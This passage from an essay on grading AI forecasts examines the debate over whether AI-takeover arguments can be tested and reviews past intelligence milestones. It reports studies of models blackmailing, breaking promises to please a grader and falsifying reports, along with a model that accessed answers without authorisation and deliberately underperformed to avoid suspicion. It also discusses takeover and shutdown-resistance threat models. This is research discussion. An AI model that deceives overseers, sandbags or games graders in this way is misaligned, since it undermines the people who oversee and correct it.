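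Marcus's later forecasts were easier to grade. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this correct. The forecast was about what AI could do by a certain date, which is a much smaller claim than that progress had stalled.

### Near misses and conditions that were not met

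A near miss deserves some credit if the forecaster can show how near it was. The commentator who writes as Teortaxes predicted that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* called this "False, but close". One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came out in time but scored worse than o3, and its successor scored about as well as o3 but came out in the fourth quarter. In this case the grader, rather than the forecaster, called the miss close and gave a score and a date as evidence.

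Anyone who gives partial credit to forecasts that narrowly failed should also take some credit away from forecasts that narrowly came true. For example, Google DeepMind's olympiad score was one point short of a gold medal in 2024 and exactly enough for one in 2025.

Teortaxes had also said the outcome depended on whether DeepSeek had the computing power and the "political will" to train and release the model. Because he named these conditions beforehand, he could fairly have cited them if DeepSeek had decided not to try. Someone who mentions a condition only after the miss has a weaker case, particularly if nobody can check whether it held. An outside shock is a better excuse when it is large and obvious, such as a war that stops chip production, and when the forecaster would have agreed in advance that it would slow AI down.

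### Prudent mistakes and bad luck

People who warn about danger are especially likely to say that they made the right mistake, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed disaster. In 2025 Brundage wrote that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this "Likely false". Someone in his position could answer that overestimating the danger was better than underestimating it.

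A large potential loss is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%. A person who thinks the chance is 5% can say so and still recommend the precaution. Saying "this year, probably" instead adds nothing to the case for it and makes the next warning less believable. Pointing to the potential loss after a missed prediction is a legitimate excuse for someone who stated both the low probability and the large loss at the start.

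Forecasters can fairly blame a miss on bad luck only if they gave a probability. Amodei put his confidence in his forecast of Nobel-level AI at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", so if the forecast fails, he can truthfully say that he allowed for it. The failure would still be some evidence that he was overconfident. Suppose a forecaster's 75% predictions come true either 75% of the time or only 25% of the time, and we initially think both are equally likely. A miss is three times as likely in the second case, so we should be 75% sure that the forecaster is overconfident after one miss, and 90% sure after two independent misses.

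### Would an opponent get away with it?

The unevenness Tetlock found suggests testing any of these excuses by imagining an opponent using it. Suppose a sceptic had predicted in March 2025 that people would still be writing most of "the code" that September, and had then defended the forecast by pointing to a few companies that had banned AI tools. Amodei would hardly have accepted that defence. Marcus would probably also reject "I only meant some abilities" from an enthusiast who had written an essay called "AI Has No Limits".

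As well as passing this test, an excuse should add a new way for the claim to be proved wrong, because two generous opponents could otherwise excuse each other forever. "AGI is delayed because companies can't get enough chips" adds one if its author also predicts that progress will speed up within a year of the shortage ending. "AGI is delayed because these things are hard to predict" adds none, and it also gives readers reason to doubt the next date the author predicts.

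Forecasters rarely do this unprompted. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that rival schools negotiate reputational bets with each other and keep scorecards that reward people for honouring the bets. An opponent who helped write the terms is well placed to object if the loser reinterprets them.

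Some people admit a missed prediction without an opponent to hold them to it. In 2023 Jessica Taylor made a sceptical forecast about a word puzzle that asked for a sequence of twenty words with certain repetitions. She said that AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but would probably still fail at "something nearby that's easy for humans". That phrase was vague enough that she could have defended the forecast by looking for a similar puzzle that models still couldn't solve. Instead, she marked it false and wrote that she had underestimated the progress of language models.

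## The charge that arguments for AI takeover cannot be tested

Jessica Taylor could mark her forecast false because it had a date. The best-known argument for AI takeover has no deadline, and critics say only the takeover itself could test it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present training methods, would have goals its makers never chose and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compared this reasoning to theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate all valuable work, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares, because their institute depends on donors who share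 their worry.

### The premises

Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they hold that a forecast is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of how training shapes an AI's goals makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. If so, nothing observable today is evidence for or against the theory, and the forecast has no support. Barnett and colleagues call such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

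Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present systems, however. An online supplement to their book lists six cases, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better.

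S.K., a writer who published an annotated copy of the essay, replied that some quirks are not human, such as GPT-4o's fixation on spirals. S.K. added that an AI with human drives could still be dangerous, as Nazi Germany was. The second point may be true, but it keeps the conclusion that AI is dangerous by dropping the claim that its drives are alien. If human failings and inhuman quirks both count as confirming the theory of alien drives, the theory predicted neither. Yudkowsky and Soares would have needed to say beforehand which behaviours they expected from alien drives but not from human ones.

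Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They write that the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. This is in tension with the charge that the theory can't be tested, because if good behaviour counts against the theory, then it is testable and doing badly. A consistent version of the complaint is that the theory in its natural form has done badly, and that its defenders rescued it by adding assumptions that no present observation can test. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee friendly language models and then claimed that their theory had always allowed for them.

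Barnett had made a similar complaint earlier, in an online reply to a statement of MIRI's strategy. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20%. He argued that a model good enough to support such confidence should also yield new predictions about the years before the disaster. Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them, which Barnett considered an evasion.

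An endpoint can indeed be easier to predict than the path to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. People are confident of these endpoints because physicists have measured half-lives on vast numbers of other atoms and the chess program has already won many games. Barnett was asking for earlier observations of this kind, which test the theory behind a prediction.

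Barnett exempted Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, from this charge because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo thinks an outcome about as bad as extinction is more likely than not. So Barnett's complaint is that MIRI's view does not commit to detailed predictions, which its holders could make without changing their conclusion.

### Whether the optimistic view is easier to test

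MIRI's defenders reply that if the two views predict the same events until it is too late, "all will be well" is just as untestable as "everyone will die". But if neither prediction has a date, only the optimistic one can be proven false. A catastrophe could refute it on any day, although there might be no survivors to observe this, while the pessimistic prediction can always be about a later day. Until a catastrophe happens, the two views can be tested against each other only if they disagree about some earlier event.

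Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through an intermediate stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft can today, and they expect developers to find and correct problems during that stage. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. But all of these models were too weak to take over. To conclude that a superintelligence would be safe, Barnett and colleagues must assume that methods that work on weak systems will keep working on strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares must assume the opposite, and neither side can yet test its assumption on a strong enough system.

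Barnett and colleagues accept that an untestable theory could be true, including the theory that today's AIs are hiding murderous goals, but they call that one implausible without specific evidence. They compare it to a coworker bringing homemade cookies to the office. It could be a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so. We can dismiss the plot because we know a great deal about coworkers, and hardly any of them are poisoners. We have no such record for superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares discount an AI's friendly talk because the AI has been trained "over and over and over" to seem friendly, whereas nobody has trained the coworker to seem generous.

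With so little evidence, each side's conclusion depends heavily on its starting point. Barnett starts from the good record of past technologies, while Yudkowsky and Soares start from evolution, which selected people for having children but gave them a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could adjust only genes, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI, directly adjusts every connection in the network, which they think makes the result much more predictable. A commenter on a repost of their essay replied that adjusting every connection is not the same as controlling what it does, since developers steer them all through a fairly simple scoring rule. That seems right, so the predictability of training remains a question for experiment.

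Whether the arguments can be tested doesn't settle what to do, either. S.K. remarks that even a 20% chance of genocide would be a reason not to build a superintelligence. Barnett's estimate was not far below that, but he still favoured going ahead because he expected enormous benefits and thought a pause would barely lower the risk.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that early tests can't reassure anyone because engineers can only test their methods on AIs too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing their goals. The methods must then work on the first try with an AI strong enough to do these things, because it would succeed if it ever tried. If they are right, we should expect AI to look manageable now whether or not it will be manageable later.

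The argument claims that a mistake after the gap would be final, and that success before the gap is little evidence of success after it. The first claim is close to true by definition, but the second doesn't follow from it. A space agency gets one chance to land a particular probe on Mars, but it tests the parachutes on Earth and learns from the tests to the extent that conditions are similar. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate reason to think that weak and strong AIs differ in ways that make success with weak ones a poor guide to success with strong ones.

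A superintelligence would have the option of taking over, which no present system has, and nobody can safely test what it would do with that option. S.K. argues that because no current model could take over or survive without people, it means little that none has tried. This is a good answer to the appeal to everyday experience, but it also means that years without a takeover are hardly evidence against the theory until AI is strong enough to take over.

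This answer is weaker if AI improves gradually. Barnett and colleagues question whether there will be a sharp line between "before" and "after". If abilities grow in small steps, the last harmless system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so tests on it will be more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising dragons, which would roast their masters once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. A better argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's position is that small steps help only if people notice the failures along the way. S.K. cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which researchers miss the bad goals of one generation of AI and discover them only in the next. The scenario is a story, not evidence, but it shows that the optimists' case depends on researchers noticing such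 failures.

The argument also implies that if good behaviour before the gap is worthless as evidence, so is bad behaviour. If a model's chance of passing a safety test is the same whether or not its training would hold up in a superintelligence, so is its chance of failing, and neither result should change anyone's mind. Anyone who accepts this has to stop citing Claude's blackmail as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares make a slightly weaker claim, that an AI's insistence on being friendly is "not very much evidence".

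### When a failure can count for more than a pass

Critics suspect that those who warn of a takeover treat both good and bad behaviour as proof of danger, just as the accusers Spee described treated both calm and fear as proof of guilt. The rule about expected belief forbids this, but it allows a failure to count for much more than a pass. Suppose models whose training would later break down misbehave in 10% of tests, and sound models in 1%. One failure then multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while one pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a model is dangerous would rise to 91% after a failure but fall only to 48% after a pass. This asymmetry is coherent because failures are rare in both kinds of model.

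The passes add up, though. Ten independent passes would lower the 50% to 28%, and thirty would lower it to 5%. In practice, repeated tests of similar models aren't independent, so thirty passes should lower the probability by less than this, but they should still lower it.

A defender could answer that only strong models can hide their motives, so good test results from weak models still count as evidence. The defender should then say in advance how capable a model must be before its good results stop counting. Otherwise, the defender can always decide after a good result that the model was clever enough to fake it.

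Evidence that models sometimes conceal things has grown since 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding cheating rather than a plan to kill people, but concealment has now been observed, and researchers can look for its causes.

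### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models behave well because their developers want them to or because they expect a good score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that aims for a high score act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Observing good behaviour therefore can't distinguish them, which makes the takeover argument look untestable.

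The researchers got around this by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Putting the same claims in a prompt would have been less reliable, because capable models often recognise such claims as a test.

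The researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken early and late in a single training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each snapshot had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
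|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence grew during training, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Later snapshots were therefore probably not just better at absorbing documents.

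To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, OpenAI's publicly available gpt-oss-120b.

The results support one important claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that rewarding good behaviour can produce a model that cares about something else. A reviewer who saw only the late snapshot that believed honesty was being graded would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, without knowing how much that depended on the belief.

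They are much weaker evidence for the claim that an AI's goals will be alien and almost impossible to predict. Wanting a high score is about the most predictable wrong goal that training could produce. Another commenter under the essay by Barnett and colleagues recalled a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, in which researchers rewarded the program for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Barnett and colleagues also list reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in scoring, among the most plausible risks from AI. Both sides would have predicted reward hacking, so observing it doesn't support either side much.

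The study followed only one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that invented documents will keep working on more capable models, which may detect that they are invented. If the method found no gap in a new model, that could mean either that the model doesn't seek to please its grader or that the documents failed to influence it.

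### Good behaviour that carried over

Yudkowsky and Soares's first example was Claude's blackmail, and Anthropic has since studied how to remove it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

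The researchers then trained the model on quite different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, but used one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

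This is the process Barnett and colleagues describe. A company found a fault, tried several remedies, and found one that worked in situations unlike those in the training data. If good behaviour never extended beyond its training examples, training the model to give users advice should not have stopped it from blackmailing people.

Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the same study too. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who judged Sonnet 4.5 by its blackmail rate would have been falsely reassured. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations and that aligning a superintelligence remains an unsolved problem.

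Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final training on good examples can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, but it also means developers have some control over which values a model adopts.

A less comforting explanation for the success of the advice training is that it might have taught the model to recognise ethical tests. A model optimising for its grader's approval would then stop blackmailing people too. Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by applying Højmark's method to a model before and after the advice training.

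### How far the results should move anyone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that present training methods tend to produce the wrong motives. Højmark's result might be twice as likely if the methods do this as if they don't. Kutasov's result might be one and a half times as likely if they don't. The second ratio is smaller because a grader-pleasing model could also have produced Kutasov's result. Together, the two results would raise the 30% to about 36%. If this person puts the chance of a takeover at 20% when the motives are wrong and 2% when they are right, their estimate of a takeover rises from about 7% to about 9%.

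Other people could defend other likelihood ratios, but probably not ones large enough to move anyone from Barnett's position to MIRI's. Moving from 20% to 80% takes a combined ratio of 16. The experiments provide evidence about which motives training produces, but only indirectly about whether an AI with the wrong motives would gain enough power to kill everyone. That last step still can't be falsified in time, though ordinary research can test the earlier steps.

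The table lists observations that should lead one side or the other to change its view. Some follow from what people have already said. The rest are suggestions, and their thresholds are only examples.

| Observation | Whose view should change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People repeatedly catch AI systems in everyday use making real plans to seize power | Barnett and colleagues should worry more | They cite the lack of such plots as evidence |
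| Several new generations of models show almost no blackmail or cheating, even in unfamiliar situations | Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less | They cite these behaviours as evidence |
| Researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, and the goals are the intended ones | Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less | S.K. suggests this as a way the argument could fail |
| A training method developed on weak models works unchanged on much stronger ones | Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less | S.K. says the argument fails if alignment transfers easily |
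| After advice training, a model's promise-breaking still shifts by more than 50 points with its beliefs about the grader | Barnett and colleagues should worry more | Suggested |
| After the same training, the shift is under 5 points, and the method still detects models known to please graders | Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less | Suggested |
| Models able to resist shutdown in a limited setting do so, and developers discover it only by accident | Barnett and colleagues should worry more | Suggested, since they expect developers to notice problems at this stage |

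## Tests of machine intelligence that were passed without settling the question

A list like that helps only if people stick to it when one of the listed observations is made. Researchers have been naming milestones for machine intelligence since the 1950s, and machines have reached many of them, yet people still disagree about whether any machine is generally intelligent. In some cases people moved the goalposts, and in others the milestone could never have shown what its proposer claimed.

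### Chess and the AI effect

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs able to beat anyone at chess would not be "exclusively chess players" but generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Although he labelled this a speculation, it implies that winning at chess is sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

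IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. It could not discuss poetry or any other subject. In 1996, after an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter had told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

That can look like an example of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once machines can do it. Anyone who always reasons this way holds an unfalsifiable view. Hofstadter knew about this habit, since his 1979 book credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that once researchers work out how to do something, people call it just a computation.

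But Hofstadter had a good reason to drop chess as a test. He had said that only a general program could win, and then Deep Blue won, though it could do nothing but play chess. A win would have been strong evidence of general intelligence only if narrow programs were very unlikely to manage it, so the test had been wrong from the start. Dropping chess would have been an evasion if Deep Blue had also been able to discuss poetry.

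### Go

Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's method to work well. Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was starting to match the real thing. In the same article, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that such a victory might take a hundred years or longer, which was a prediction about difficulty and not a claim that winning would show intelligence.

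In March 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick promising moves and judge positions, and learned first from human games and then from games against itself. This method was more general than Deep Blue's. A successor, AlphaZero, used a single training procedure to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, although each trained copy could play only one of them.

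Later research showed that a program could play Go better than any human without understanding the game as a human does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though human amateurs could beat it easily. It won by letting KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, a threat that people readily see. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the project and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. Wins over champions therefore don't show that a machine grasps Go as well as a person with the same record would, if the machine won in a different way.

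### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense easily resolves. Terry Winograd's original example, from 1972, was "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such sentences as an alternative to the Turing test, and he developed the idea with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They claimed that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person. They also tried to choose sentences that nobody could solve from word statistics.

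A 2016 contest required entrants to score 90% on simpler pronoun problems before attempting Winograd schemas. The best entrant scored 58%, so the main round never took place. By 2019, language models trained on similar sentences scored about 90% on a public set of 273 schemas.

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording. For *WinoGrande* (2019), they collected about 44,000 new problems and used an algorithm to filter out those with statistical giveaways. The best model scored 79% on the remaining problems, compared with 94% for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern and their coauthors accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense. The WinoGrande results support this conclusion for the models of 2019, but less strongly for later ones, since GPT-4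 scored 87.5% in 2023.

### What Turing predicted

The oldest and best-known test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by polling people on how they use the words. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. He granted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could play well. He therefore treated success as good evidence of thinking but failure as inconclusive.

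Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, computers with a memory of about a billion bits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes. He also predicted that educated people would by then speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected the meaning of "thinking" to widen as machines improved, which is the opposite of the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as intelligence once machines can do it.

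The first prediction came true more than twenty years late, on machines with far more memory than Turing predicted. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when it was a bot. But the chats were shorter than Turing allowed, and each player had only one partner, so players couldn't compare a machine with a person directly. The second prediction has failed, because people who say that machines think can still expect to be contradicted.

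### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human in conversations lasting five minutes. The organisers took their 30% pass mark from Turing's first prediction, which was a guess about how far machines would get by 2000. He never said that fooling 30% of interrogators would show that a machine could think.

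Critics also objected that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which let judges excuse its mistakes and evasions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" People who rejected the university's announcement weren't moving the goalposts, because Turing had not set 30% as the passing mark.

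### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the game much more carefully in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results they first reported in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator talked to a person and an AI at once on a split screen, and after five minutes chose which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

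The researchers tested two leading models of the time, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B. As baselines, they used GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators couldn't tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot a better system would mean little. Some versions of the models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the human.

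| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. Both models passed with the persona prompt. Interrogators would pick a perfect imitation as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The games were short, but UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models also passed in a later experiment with 15-minute games, which used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5.

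By Reading's 30% standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed without any persona, and ELIZA would have come close among the Prolific participants. A program with ELIZA's 27% rate would fool at least 10 of 30 judges about 29% of the time. The comparison is rough because Reading's judges and format were different, but Goostman's score of 10 out of 30 was weak evidence that it was better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

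The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt after trying five prompts on seven models, so they deserve some of the credit for the success. Bergen said the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They ran the test in Finnish, which models see much less of during training, and recorded beforehand their prediction that the model would fail. The model passed, with 17 of 36 judges identifying the human, 16 choosing the model and 3 undecided. The study shows that a model can write itself a good persona, but it had too few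 judges to show that Finns can't tell the model from a human. The result is also compatible with people being right about two times in three.

### What passing the Turing test measured

Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI should know. A model therefore has to hide what it knows to pass. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, argues that the test discourages high intelligence, since seeming inhumanly clever would reveal that a witness was a machine. Bergen now describes the test as increasingly a measure of "humanlikeness".

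Turing foresaw that a machine would need to hide some of its abilities. In one of his sample exchanges, the machine waits 30 seconds before answering an addition problem and gets it wrong. Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that many criticisms of the test, including the complaint that it rewards fooling people, come from a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. Turing also expected interrogators to ask about almost any field of human activity. Five minutes of small talk falls well short of that, so the models passed an easier test than the one he had in mind.

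Some people denied that AI had passed. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the view that nobody should say AI has passed until it does so under further conditions. Asking for a harder version isn't necessarily goalpost-moving, because a harder standard can predate the recent results. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a bet on a Turing test that required two-hour interviews. But someone who accepted five-minute conversations until a machine passed should explain what they expect a longer one to reveal.

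### Mathematics

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. They offered this as a forecast, not as a test of general intelligence. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. It searched through huge numbers of equations and could do nothing else, so it was no better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue.

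Recent results are harder to dismiss on those grounds because they come from general-purpose language models. After the olympiad gold medals of 2025, AI systems moved on to famous open problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof the next day and confirmed it was valid.

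The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, because it was an important unsolved problem, not as a test of intelligence. Unlike a Turing test result, the proof can be checked without relying on a judge's impressions. But the checkers can't show how much of the credit belongs to the machine. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

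Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the proof "as historic as it gets", but noted that nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Williams asked whether the proof was a warning of dangerously advanced AI.

The proof is overwhelming evidence that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. It is weaker evidence about other work, because a computer can check a proof instantly and give the model feedback on each attempt. Few other jobs offer feedback as fast and reliable. A sceptic who gives this reason has a better case than one who now says that mathematics never required intelligence. If the reason is right, AI should do much worse at work that nobody can check quickly, and researchers can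 test whether it does.

### Many tests, few of them run

When executives at Nvidia and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was arriving with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they didn't name a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore compared Astra against tests researchers had proposed. The society, an association of AGI researchers, found no generally accepted test. A 2020 survey it cites covered seven proposals, including Turing's. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Others require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or study as a university student, and the Nilsson employment test requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid for. The society added many more, from video games to self-driving cars.

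Astra scored high on several recent benchmarks, including one of the ARC-AGI tests, which use unfamiliar puzzles. But for the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society could cite only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. It also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. Several of the tests would be slow and expensive to run, since a robot would need years to earn a degree and the employment test covers jobs across a whole economy.

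The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to verify it. Deep Blue and AlphaGo together could beat the world's best players at chess and Go, but that didn't make either system more general.

ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that "there will never be a single test". This view is reasonable, but anyone who holds it should say which combination of results would be enough, since otherwise they can always ask for one more. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did this by listing ten very different tasks and agreeing that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

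## Telling a corrected test from a moved goalpost

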